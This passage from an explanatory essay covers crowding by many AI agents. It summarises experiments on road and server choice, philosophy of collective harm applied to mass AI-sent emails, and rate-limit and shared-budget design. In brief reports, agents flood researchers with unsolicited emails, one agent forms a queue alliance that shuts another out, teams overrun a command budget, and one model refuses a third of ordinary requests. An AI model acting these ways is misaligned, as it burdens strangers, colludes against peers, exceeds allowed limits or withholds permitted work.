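Warning only some of the agents worked better. In groups of 20, the average time was 71 minutes when all the agents received yesterday's times and 95 minutes when they all received the tip and warning. It was 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the other 15 received yesterday's times, because the warned agents' reluctance offset the others' eagerness.

The size of the effect varied by model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither locked onto one road. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering reduced its time under the warning to 70 to 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, locked onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. Every prompt also asked the agents to think about how other drivers would react, which may have encouraged them to outguess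 one another.

Twelve groups of 20 people did much better, averaging about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people habitually took the recommended road and others avoided it, which may be why the groups stayed balanced. The agents had no such mix. With the warning, 98 out of 100 took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time.

Ezaki and colleagues then put people and agents on the same roads and gave everyone the tip and warning. They ran eight groups of each mix.

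| Group of 20 | People's average | Agents' average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

The more agents there were, the more the people took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, the people got to work in well under an hour, while the agents were delayed. If such agents were running real errands, their users would presumably be the ones kept waiting. The group average doesn't show this gap. In the evenly mixed groups, the average was only 2 minutes above the ideal, although the agents took 9 minutes longer than the people.

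### From an idle server to a crowded one

The warned agents avoided the resource that had spare capacity. In a later experiment, agents first made the same mistake and then the opposite one. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one computing job to finish before a deadline and a choice of two servers, A and B. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the outdated official status report still listed it as down.

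The two models tested, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, never chose A in 1,152 decisions when their instructions contained only the basic rules, or those rules plus a reminder. When the instructions included a 69-word explanation that A might recover and the status report had a more detailed layout, Haiku tried A 99% of the time and Luna 58%. With the same explanation and the compact report, both figures were around 1%.

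In the next test, all nine agents saw a record showing that a request to A had just succeeded. Nine jobs remained, with time for one more attempt. A could process six jobs and B two, so the best possible split would finish eight. In four of the five models tested, virtually every valid request went to A, which finished six jobs while B sat idle. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent more requests to B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 74%, the group would have finished 7.4 on average.

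These agents were not sacrificing the group for their own benefit. If the other eight all choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of finishing its job there but would be certain to finish it at B. The agents also weren't copying one another, because they chose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. In most of the conditions where choices varied, the average number of jobs finished was close to what the researchers predicted by treating each agent's choice as an independent random draw with the same uneven odds.

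Telling the agents how many of them there were did not help. Haiku chose A in every decision whether or not it knew that nine agents were waiting, and Luna's average did not change. Similarly, Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models their partner was an identical copy reduced unwanted agreement by only 2 percentage points. This may be because every agent gets the same new information, and agents that reason alike may draw the same conclusion from it. Knowing what the others have already chosen would be more useful, but only if the information is current. On the two roads, adding yesterday's travel times to the bare tip raised the average from 64 minutes to 80.

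Giving each agent something different did help. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol went from 6.0 finished jobs to 7.4, and Gemini from 4.9 to 7.4. To test whether the numbers had to differ within a group, the researchers gave some groups one shared number and others nine different ones, using the same 24 numbers in both conditions. Sol finished 5.1 jobs with a shared number and 7.25 with different ones, although overall it chose A almost as often in one condition as in the other. With a shared number, 17 of the 24 groups sent every job to A and finished six, just as they had without a number. In the other seven groups, most of the agents switched to B together, and the group finished only two to four jobs.

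Giving agents random numbers does not always spread them out. Haiku did not use the numbers, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained one. Haiku agents did spread out when given an explicit rule that sent those with low numbers to B and everyone else to A.

Crowding may also do no harm. Suppose n jobs are waiting, servers A and B can process a and b jobs per round, and h rounds remain. If every agent keeps choosing A, the number of jobs needlessly left unfinished is min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha). With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round, that is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs it is 6 − 6 = 0, and with nine jobs and two rounds it is 9 − 9 = 0. The Haiku agents all chose A in each of these cases, and their losses matched the formula exactly. Identical choices are a warning sign, but they do harm only when the total exceeds what the target can handle in the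 time available.

### Do more capable agents crowd more?

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) argues that why agents crowd the same target depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that has room for one to six of them. Each agent runs a small, old language model (GPT-2, Pythia or OPT), which sees how many agents tried in recent rounds and predicts the next number. Code outside the model converts this prediction into a probability that the agent will try. In the simplest version, each agent effectively flips a weighted coin, trying with probability 2/7 if there is room for two. In more sophisticated versions, the agents run different models, learn from experience whether to follow or act against their predictions, and form groups with others of similar disposition.

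When the resource had room for less than about half the agents, choosing by coin flip led to the fewest overloads. When it had more room than that, the most sophisticated versions did best and hardly ever overloaded it. Johnson explains the difference by the size of the groups that act together. A group of seven overloads any resource with room for six or fewer, while two groups of three that make opposite choices fit wherever there is room for three. When the resource was scarce, agents that split into groups therefore overloaded it less often than agents that learned but formed no groups.

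The coin is an odd baseline, however, because it is set to make average demand equal to capacity. It overloads the resource in about 32% of rounds when there is room for two and 36% when there is room for five, so extra room does not make it safer. Among the agents that formed groups, only three or four typically used the resource, even when there was room for more. That avoids overloads but leaves capacity unused, which a count of overloads does not measure.

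"Intelligence" is also a loose term for what Johnson varied. The sophisticated agents had more variety, learning and grouping, but their language models were no more capable, and the groups came from code outside the models. Johnson does report that GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the small models in the same game. Experiments with newer models gave mixed results. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini on the roads, but GPT-6 Luna still jammed one road while reasoning, and Sol and Opus both reasoned before sending all their jobs to one server.

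Johnson suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars identical, cheap software. The advice may be sound, but it relies on each car making its own random choice. If the software always made the same choice in every car, all seven could go to charge at once.

### From roads and servers to inboxes

No agent in these experiments had to decide whom to email, and outreach differs from traffic in ways that could ease or worsen crowding.

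A driver in a traffic jam notices it and loses time. On the mixed roads, the agents that crowded together were the ones delayed. The sender of the tenth email to the engineer loses almost nothing, and may take the silence that follows for ordinary lack of interest. An overloaded server rejects jobs, so an agent can tell that it should try elsewhere, but an inbox normally accepts everything. Agents that keep crowding a road when they lose 69 minutes each are unlikely to spread out when the harm falls on someone else and they get no sign of it.

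Timing makes crowding easier to avoid in outreach, however. The commuters and the computing jobs had to choose simultaneously, but emails go out over hours or days, so a later sender could check what earlier ones had done. Agents can then choose different targets without randomness, provided there is a record and they consult it. In the AI Village, a group chat did not reliably lead agents to do this.

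There are also far more people to write to than roads or servers to use, so chance alone should rarely lead too many agents to the same person. Jeff Sebo received about 40 emails in a week from iLands, a platform with 27,000 agents. If each agent had written to ten people picked at random from 100,000 academics and writers, he could have expected about three. Those assumptions are only illustrative, but they suggest that many agents had similar reasons for choosing him. The agents had their own histories and interests, which ought to have spread their choices, but they were all AI agents, and Sebo studies the welfare of AI systems.

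The naming task that Ballestero and colleagues used is probably a better guide to outreach than the roads or the servers. Choosing a professional athlete from memory is much like choosing a well-known researcher to write to, because there are many options and some names come to mind first. Two copies of a model gave the same answer 58% of the time when there was no reward for matching or differing, which is the situation of an assistant that hasn't been told other assistants are writing too. A real assistant's choice also depends on its user, task and search results, and nobody yet knows how much these would lower the figure.

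## Has any single agent done wrong, and who answers for the total?

Anyone who wanted to defend one of the roughly 40 emails that reached Jeff Sebo could argue like this:

1. With or without this email, Sebo's week would have been almost the same.
2. An act that changes almost nothing for anybody is permissible.
3. So it was permissible to send this email.
4. The same goes for each of the others, so it was permissible to send all 40.

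Philosophers have argued over this reasoning for decades, mostly as it applies to pollution, voting and factory farming. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, describes two ways to resist it. One is to deny that the act changes almost nothing. The other is to accept that and look for an objection that doesn't depend on the difference the act makes. A good reply also shouldn't reject the defence in cases where it holds. If Sebo had received only two emails that week, the defence would probably have held for both.

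### The harmless torturers

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the model case. In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but together the turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses one button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

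Parfit thought each torturer was acting just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days, and he considered two explanations. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer causes a lot of suffering in total by adding a tiny amount to each of a thousand people. Parfit believed this but preferred not to rely on it, because many people he knew thought a torturer would do nothing wrong if he came to work alone, found the victims already in pain from natural causes, and pressed the button once. If they are right, the effect of one press can't be what makes a press wrong on an ordinary day. Parfit therefore preferred the second explanation, that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

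Sebo's emails look like such a set. But Parfit requires each member of the group to know the relevant facts and believe that enough others will act the same way, a condition that matters a great deal for AI agents. The torturers know that their colleagues are at work, but an iLands agent with no record of other agents' emails may have had no reason to expect 39 more.

What people know also matters when they are trying to help. Parfit imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart bound for a thousand thirsty men. Someone then arrives with another pint and sees that the cart is full. This latecomer has no reason to add the pint, since it would only make the cart overflow. The earlier helpers did nothing wrong, because they had no reason to expect an extra pint. The sender of the tenth email to the retired engineer is in the latecomer's position but can't see how many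 emails came before.

Nefsky asks what makes an act part of the harmful set. If an email made no difference, its defender can say that it was not one of the emails that did the harm. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whose account she examines, answers that people act together when each intends to do their part in a joint project. This covers the fundraising office's team of ten agents, which have a joint goal, but not the ten supporters' separate assistants, which have only parallel goals. Kutz calls harm in the second case unstructured. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that even in a joint project, membership is not enough, and one's own act must also be able to influence the outcome.

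Parfit came to doubt his answer too. He had called it a mistake to ignore what groups do, but in *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), a rough and unfinished draft, he says "the mistake was mine". To work out who belongs to the group, one has to check whose acts have some real effect, however small, and those effects can then provide the explanation. He also came to think that each person can act rightly, given what the others do, while all of them together act wrongly. He held that only individuals can be blamed, so in such a case there may be nobody to blame.

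### The twentieth message

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues instead that each act might make a difference. Suppose a reader tolerates 19 messages but abandons the inbox at the 20th, which does 20 units of harm. If each sender has a 1 in 20 chance of sending the 20th message, the expected harm of each message is 20 × 1/20, or 1 unit. Most messages do no harm, but a sender who expects to do less than 1 unit of good should still not write. Kagan's own example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Each shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm of each purchase is the suffering of one chicken.

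Kagan then corrects an important detail. Whether a message makes a difference depends on the total number that arrive, not on the sender's place in the queue. If exactly 20 messages arrive, the reader gives up at the last one, but all 20 senders made the difference, because only 19 messages would have arrived if any of them had held back. If 27 arrive, no single sender made the difference, because even without the 20th message, the next one would have made the reader give up. The 1 in 20 therefore has to be the chance that the total, including one's own message, is exactly 20.

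| What the sender believes about the total | Chance that it is exactly 20 | Expected harm of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 11 to 30, all equally likely | 1 in 20 | 1 unit |
| Exactly 20 | Certain | 20 units |
| About 3 | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| About 40 | Almost none | Almost nothing |

The last two rows leave room for Budolfson's argument in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018). He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If sales passed 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the following month. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that one more purchase will not affect how many shirts Richard makes. So the expected effect of one act can be far smaller than the average effect of all such acts, and people often know enough to tell when it is.

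Kagan allows for this. If a reliable caller told the shopper that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, one more purchase could not trigger an order, and Kagan would have no objection based on its consequences. Norcross, who makes the same kind of argument against eating meat, thinks that objections like Budolfson's fail and that even quite different estimates would still justify giving up meat. Budolfson's objection seems stronger for email, because a reader can abandon an inbox for good only once, and a sender who expects very few or very many messages is far from the point where that happens. The butcher, by contrast, reorders at every multiple of 25, so a shopper with no inside information always has the same chance of triggering an order.

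Budolfson also notices the perverse consequence that factory farms could make every purchase blameless by wasting so many animals that no single purchase affected how many they raised. Similarly, if a platform's agents are sure to send somebody 40 emails, no single email determines whether that person is harmed, so each is easier to excuse than if there had been 20.

Nefsky objects that some harms have no threshold. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* quotes her example of a lake where overfishing stops the fish from replenishing their numbers, though there may be no particular fish whose removal does this. If there is no threshold, nobody has a chance of crossing one. Kagan thinks a harm without a threshold is impossible. If a torture victim is asked whether it hurts after each of a thousand switches is flipped, the answer is no at the start and yes at the end, so it must change at some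 switch. *Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr 2024) finds that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every case, but not necessarily one that anyone could perceive. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing that threshold may do no harm that matters.

*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) replies that many such harms are gradual rather than vague, so each fish caught makes things slightly worse. This seems right for most crowding by agents. If the reader's attention fades evenly, each message is certain to do 1 unit of harm, the same as its expected harm if there were a sharp threshold. The reader also notices the minute it takes to read an email, whereas the victim can't feel one turn of the torturers' switch. Nefsky's objection may be stronger where the damage is hard to notice, such as a slow loss of trust in messages from strangers.

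Nefsky has another objection to judging acts by their expected harm, and it seems harder to answer. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a large car for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who hardly ever drives except for an occasional hike in the woods. If two of their trips cause the same emissions and give the same pleasure, anyone judging by expected harm must condemn both trips or neither. Most people would want to criticise Lavish but not Green. Likewise, an assistant that writes to one stranger a year and an agent that writes to a hundred a day may send exactly the same email. We can't distinguish them by weighing that email's expected harm, so at least some of the judgement has to be about how an agent behaves over time.

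### One rash agent

Harm from many acceptable acts is easy to confuse with harm from a single agent's mistake, a problem that also grows with the number of agents. Suppose each of the hospital's ten agents considers announcing the appeal in the local paper before the hospital has approved it. One announcement would be enough to do harm, and each agent has a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If the agents judge independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, compared with 10% for one agent.

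Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) shows that a group of agents can cause harm even when each cares only about the common good. If each acts on its own judgement, the group goes ahead more often than it should, because the most optimistic agent makes the decision.

The curse depends on somebody making a mistake, and a single act does all the harm. With the ten emails, every agent can be right that the engineer would welcome a message like its own, and the first email does some good. A majority vote among the ten agents would almost certainly stop the announcement, but a vote on whether the engineer would like to hear about the appeal wouldn't stop the emails, because all ten would say yes and then write.

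Using copies of one model also reduces one of the two problems and worsens the other. If all ten agents always reached the same judgement, the chance of a rash announcement would fall back to 10%, the same as for a single agent. But their similarity would make them more likely to choose the same donor.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages agents from acting alone in such cases. The EA Forum (2022) entry on the unilateralist's curse suggests deciding as a group, talking to the others first, or deferring to what they believe or do. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support the principle, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. When the problem is crowding, deferring to what others do could even backfire, since an agent that sees nine others writing to the engineer might take that as approval.

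### Choosing for every copy

An agent that can't find out what the others are doing can still ask which rule it would want every copy in its position to follow. Take the ten emails again, where the first saves the engineer 5 minutes and each takes 1 minute to read. If all ten copies write, the engineer loses 5 minutes, and if none does, the engineer gains nothing. But suppose each copy writes with probability p. The engineer's expected gain in minutes is then

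5 × (1 − (1 − p)^10) − 10p

The first part is the 5 minutes multiplied by the chance that at least one email arrives, and the second is the average reading time. The gain peaks at about 2.5 minutes, when p is about 16%. That is worse than the 4 minutes gained by assigning one sender, but much better than losing 5, and it needs no communication.

The agent needs to know roughly how many copies there are. If there are 1,000 and each assumes there are ten, the engineer will get about 160 emails.

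People have long judged acts by asking "What if everyone did that?", despite objections from philosophers. Kagan sets this approach aside because he thinks an act's rightness should depend on its own consequences. In his 1988 draft, Parfit repeats a common warning that "it can be disastrous to ignore what other people will in fact do". For example, if nine of ten people have already decided to stay at home, a rule designed for ten volunteers may be wrong for the tenth.

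These objections are weaker for copies of one model. A person can usually treat other people's choices as fixed, but copies with the same instructions tend to choose alike because the same process produces each choice. A defender of one agent's email might also say, as *Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural injustice* (2023) argues of some acts, that it made no difference because someone else would otherwise have done something similar. But a consideration that leads one copy to hold back will probably lead many others to hold back too. The naming experiments showed, however, that the likeness is only partial and is weaker between different models, so this reasoning gives an agent less guidance in a group of different models.

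Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave and why, lists correlation among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. Copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers learned in training), so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and ask which response would be best as a policy. That exercise is about many people making a request of one model. To avoid crowding, an agent would have to reverse it and imagine many copies about to contact one person.

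Researchers tested a simple version of "What if everyone did that?" in GovSim, the simulations in which even the best model sustained a shared resource only about half the time. Each simulation had five agents running the same model. In one version, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) added a sentence to each agent's prompt saying that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups that received the sentence were significantly better at sustaining the resource. When *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the test, larger models could cooperate with or without the sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. In September 2026, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* used GovSim to study how agents govern themselves.

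It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from moral reasoning, because the sentence also told the agents the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have had to work out. An agent deciding whether to email a stranger has no such figure. To calculate one, somebody would have to know how many messages the stranger can handle and how many agents are likely to write.

### Who could have known, and who could have changed it?

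Parfit warns in a 1988 draft against assuming that people who cause harm together share a fixed quantity of blame. Two people who murder somebody together don't each deserve half the blame of a single murderer. So showing that a platform should have acted doesn't excuse the user, and measuring each agent's part in the harm is a separate problem. It is better to judge each party's responsibility by what it could see and what it could change.

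| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its own log and any shared record | Its own next action |
| User | What their own agents send | The goal, the number of agents and what they may do |
| Platform | What all the agents on it send | Incentives, defaults and limits for all of them |
| Model developer | Use of its models, as far as contracts and privacy rules allow | How every copy tends to behave |

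The case against an individual agent depends on whether it could have found out about the others. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that doing the best act available to you isn't always enough. If you belong to a group that could do better, and you could persuade it to, you ought to persuade it. In the AI Village, the agents had a group chat, so before considering writing to Linus Torvalds, Claude Opus 4.5 could have asked whether anyone already had. On iLands, the agents probably had no common record to check. In any case, an agent can do little to compensate anybody, so finding it at fault is mainly useful to the people who train and instruct it.

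A user with one assistant, much like Kagan's shopper, has little idea of the total and little influence over it. Somebody who launches ten agents, or asks for as many contacts as possible, is choosing a large total and can't excuse it by saying that one message changes almost nothing. Parfit's draft suggests judging such a choice as if all its small effects on many people fell on one person. By that test, the Village's 157 acts of kindness, at a minute each, are like taking more than two and a half hours from one stranger. Adam Binksmith might still call this minimal, but he would have to defend it as a single decision to take that much of one person's time.

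The argument that one email makes no difference mostly fails for a platform, because the platform's choice covers many emails at once. If a reader gives up at 20 messages and 40 are on their way, stopping one achieves nothing, but limiting the total to 19 keeps the reader from giving up. iLands could count what its agents sent, and by charging them it gave them a reason to look for money. Its founder denied that anybody had orchestrated the emails, which addresses intent but not whether the company should have foreseen the total.

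A platform may owe something even for harm it could not have foreseen. Nefsky retells an example from Kutz in which two friends go for a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins it. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, but may still owe the gardener an apology or some help with the cost. A platform could owe the same to people who received emails in the first week, when it had not expected the problem. Once people had complained, it could no longer say that it had no reason to expect more emails.

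Developers are the furthest removed from any particular email. Anthropic did not choose the Village's goal or send Rob Pike an email, so the people who blamed it had a weak case. The case for blaming a developer is stronger when the same choice recurs across many unrelated users. If Bruce Schneier is right that training has taught models to treat him as someone to write to about security, no user or platform caused that tendency, and only the developers can remove it from the models. They would first have to know about it, and the evidence may be scattered across the inboxes of people who have never been their customers.

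The hardest case is when ten companies' assistants each send the engineer one email. Each company can truthfully say that its own email made little difference, so the original argument now applies to companies instead of agents. The engineer can see all ten emails but did nothing to cause them. But Parfit's point about persuading the group still applies to the companies. If they could easily agree to share a count of who has written to whom, a company that never proposes it has failed to do something it should have done, even if its one email was harmless.

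## Can rate limits and shared budgets cap the total?

Even if the ten companies shared a count of who had written to the engineer, they would still need a rule for what to do when the count got too high. The usual rule is a rate limit, a cap on how many actions a system accepts in a given time. Operators use rate limits mainly to keep their own machines from overloading. Rate limits can also protect a stranger's inbox if they cap the messages it receives from all senders combined.

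### The token bucket

Many systems enforce rate limits with a token bucket, which holds up to a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate until it is full. These tokens are permits, unrelated to iLands' currency or to the text tokens that language models process. Each action uses one token, and the system refuses the action if less than one is left.

Suppose an agent's bucket holds three tokens, gains one an hour, and is full at 9:00.

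| Time | Emails attempted | Tokens available | Sent | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9:30 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 10:00 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11:00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 15:00 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Between 11:00 and 15:00, the bucket would have gained four tokens, but it had room for only three. In any period of t hours, the agent can send at most 3 + t emails, or 11 in an eight-hour day. The bucket's size limits how many emails the agent can send at once, and the refill rate limits its long-run average. A simpler limit of 24 emails a day, reset at midnight, would allow the same average, but an agent could send 24 emails just before midnight and another 24 just after.

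The designer also has to decide whether the system discards a refused request, holds it in a queue, or sends it back. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, which sets out how much customers may use the company's models through its programming interface, describes a token bucket that sends requests back with an error message, usually stating how many seconds to wait. A queue saves the sender from having to resend the request, but it only postpones the problem if demand stays high. If an agent writes five emails an hour and the bucket releases one, the queue grows by four every hour.

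### What should the limit count?

Suppose each of iLands' 27,000 agents may send one message a week. If they all do, and the messages are spread evenly among the same 1,000 people, each person gets 27 a week, though no agent exceeds its limit. If Jeff Sebo's 40 emails came from 40 different agents, this limit would not have blocked any of them. To guarantee that nobody gets more than one message a week, a per-agent limit would have to hold each agent to about one message every 500 years, because all 27,000 might choose the same person.

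A per-recipient limit assigns a bucket to each recipient rather than to each agent. If each bucket allows one message a week, the platform delivers 1,000 of the 27,000 messages and refuses the rest. Doubling the number of agents would increase the refusals, but nobody would get a second message that week.

However, the refused agents may write to other people instead. If each finds someone who has had no message that week, 27,000 people get one message each, and at a minute per message they still lose 450 hours in total. A per-recipient limit prevents any one person from getting too many messages, but a platform that wants to reduce the total also needs to cap the total. It also has to decide who counts as one recipient. If the limit applies to each address, a charity with ten published addresses could still get ten messages.

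Per-agent limits are still useful for dividing up the total allowance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one busy customer can fill a shared queue and delay everyone else's work even when the total stays within its limit. Anthropic's customers can deal with this by capping individual workspaces within their organisation's limit. An organisation that may use 40,000 input tokens a minute can restrict one workspace to 30,000, which always leaves 10,000 for the others.

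Large companies already use per-recipient limits. At LinkedIn, the many services that might contact the same member submit their messages to a system called Air Traffic Controller, which tracks all outgoing messages and chooses when and how to deliver them, according to Apache Samza's *Air Traffic Controller with Samza at LinkedIn*. The Next Web's *LinkedIn is working harder to send you less email* (2015) reported that the company was also planning daily and monthly limits on emails. LinkedIn had cut its email by about half before it announced the controller, so the cut is not evidence that the controller worked.

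WhatsApp goes further and limits the total number of marketing messages a person receives from all businesses. The limit depends partly on how many of these messages the person has been reading and how full their inbox is, according to WhatsApp's *Per-user marketing template message limits*. If the person replies to a business, that business's marketing messages don't count towards the limit for the next 24 hours. The limit doesn't apply in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Japan or South Korea.

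WhatsApp can do this because every message passes through its own system. No single system handles all email, so if ten platforms each let one message a week through to the engineer, the engineer can get ten a week even though every platform enforces its limit.

A sender can also get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. WhatsApp used to limit how many people a business could contact from each phone number, so a business could raise its allowance by adding numbers. 360dialog's *Capacity, Quality Rating, and Messaging Limits* reports that all the numbers in one business portfolio now share a single allowance, which starts at 250 people in 24 hours for a new business. Counting by owner would help with agents too, since one user may run hundreds, but only if the platform can tell who owns each agent.

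### Who gets the slot?

A limit that allows 1,000 messages out of 27,000 blocks 96% of them, and some of those would have been useful. Suppose a researcher has time to read one message a week from a stranger, and 27 agents each have a message to send. Each message takes 1 minute to read. One agent has found an error that would waste 30 minutes of the researcher's time, and each of the other 26 could save the researcher 3 minutes.

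| How the platform chooses | Researcher's net gain |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 2 minutes if the useful message arrives late, 29 if it arrives first |
| Lottery | 3 minutes on average |
| Highest expected value | 29 minutes if the estimates are right |
| Auction | 29 minutes if the useful message's sender bids most, otherwise 2 |

First come, first served is simple, but it favors agents that write quickly. The agent that found the error probably spent longer on its message than the others did. If agents learn that slots run out on Monday morning, they will all write then, whether or not they have anything ready. Racing also adds load, as in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

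A lottery removes the advantage of speed but rewards extra entries. A user who enters 26 copies of an agent instead of one raises their chance from 1 in 27 to 1 in 2. The platform would therefore have to give each owner one ticket, which brings back the problem of identifying owners.

Choosing messages by expected value is the best method if somebody can estimate the value. Senders are unlikely to estimate it well, even when they are honest. In the hospital example, each of the ten agents would have scored its own email at 5 minutes. A platform could predict what readers will want from the messages they have opened before, as WhatsApp does to some extent. But it might rank a warning about an error low because the reader has never received one.

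Agents can also trade priority in a queue. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 20 cheap hours to share on one processor. Each agent's job took 10 hours in two stages, so only two could finish at the low price. An agent that had finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue by going to the back itself. In four of six trials, agent A did this, always for C. When the favour was free, A and C tended to use up the cheap hours, and B could not afford to finish. When it cost $80, the alliance was short-lived and fewer trials ended with an agent shut out. Six trials are not many, but the agents explained their reasoning explicitly in writing, and A described its favour to C as "creating an ally".

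An auction makes such favours expensive, and extra accounts don't help a bidder who wants a single slot, because the accounts would only bid against one another. But an auction measures what a message is worth to its sender. An agent with a 1 in 100 chance of winning a $20 job could reasonably bid up to 20 cents. Someone who has noticed an error in the researcher's work but gains nothing by reporting it may bid nothing.

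None of the four methods suits every message. A platform could set aside part of each person's allowance for urgent warnings, or exempt people the recipient has already answered, so that an earlier sales pitch does not block a security report.

### Two agents and one remaining slot

Even a good rule fails if two agents can use the same slot. For example, if the limit is one email to the engineer, agents A and B can both check a shared record, see that no email has been sent, and each send one.

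| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the record | | 0 sent |
| 2 | | Reads the record | 0 sent |
| 3 | Sends its email | | 0 sent |
| 4 | | Sends its email | 0 sent |
| 5 | Adds 1 to the 0 it read | | 1 sent |
| 6 | | Adds 1 to the 0 it read | 1 sent |

Both agents followed the rule, but the engineer got two emails and the record shows only one. Programmers call this a race condition. Checking the record more carefully would not help, because it was correct when each agent read it.

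An atomic update solves this by combining the check and the change in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Each agent tells the database to change the record from 0 to 1 only if it still shows 0, and to report whether the change succeeded. The database handles A's instruction first and reports success. By the time it handles B's, the record shows 1, so the change fails and B learns that the slot is taken before it sends anything.

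A shared budget uses the same step with larger numbers. Before acting, an agent reserves the amount it needs, and the system immediately subtracts that amount from the budget. If the action succeeds, the agent confirms the reservation and the amount stays spent. If it fails, the agent releases the reservation and the amount goes back into the budget.

Sometimes the agent can't tell which of these happened, for example because its connection broke just after it told the mail server to send the email. If the agent releases the slot and the email did go out, another agent will send a second one. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes counting the reservation against the budget for as long as the outcome is unknown. This may waste a slot, but that is usually a smaller mistake than sending an extra email.

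The race is a practical problem. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases in which agents had overspent, in the worst case by about $2,150. Khan found them by searching public bug reports for such problems, so they show that overspending recurs but not how often. Khan also reproduced the race with several agents drawing on one budget. The agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs without a lock and in none with a properly locked counter.

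Reserving money is harder than reserving emails. An email to a stranger always uses one slot, but the cost of a model's answer depends on its length, which nobody knows in advance. To avoid overspending, Khan's default method reserves four to six times the real cost. At five times the cost, agents with a $10 budget could run only two $1 tasks at once, although they could afford ten. More precise estimates nearly eliminated the excess but added a second or more to every request.

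*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested whether agents could stop in time by looking at the remaining budget. A planner, an executor and a verifier, all running the same model, shared a budget of 20 commands to complete a task.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands issued |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team can see the live count | 4 of 5 | 29 in the median run |
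| System refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |
| Fixed quotas of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 | 20 at most |

The live count helped a lot, but only enforcement kept the team within the limit. With enforcement, the team made about as much progress as before, so most of the extra commands had apparently achieved little. The exact rates are uncertain because each arrangement was run only five times, but the gap between 57 commands and 20 is too large to be due to chance.

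In an earlier round of the same work, Heng's limit made no difference in 27 runs. It counted entries in an internal ledger, while the teams were issuing too many commands, between 22 and 67, so it never took effect. Similarly, a platform that counted only emails would not count messages an agent sent through contact forms instead.

The quotas in the table split the budget in advance, with 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier. *Agent Contracts* (2026) builds on this idea by requiring that the budgets an agent gives its helpers add up to no more than its own. Quotas need no shared counter, so there is no race condition. They also remove the incentive to rush that agents with separate interests have when they share a budget, since another agent may take whatever one leaves. But an agent that needs little leaves part of its quota unused while others run out, and no quota can divide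 a single email to the engineer among ten agents.

### How sensible retries jammed a network

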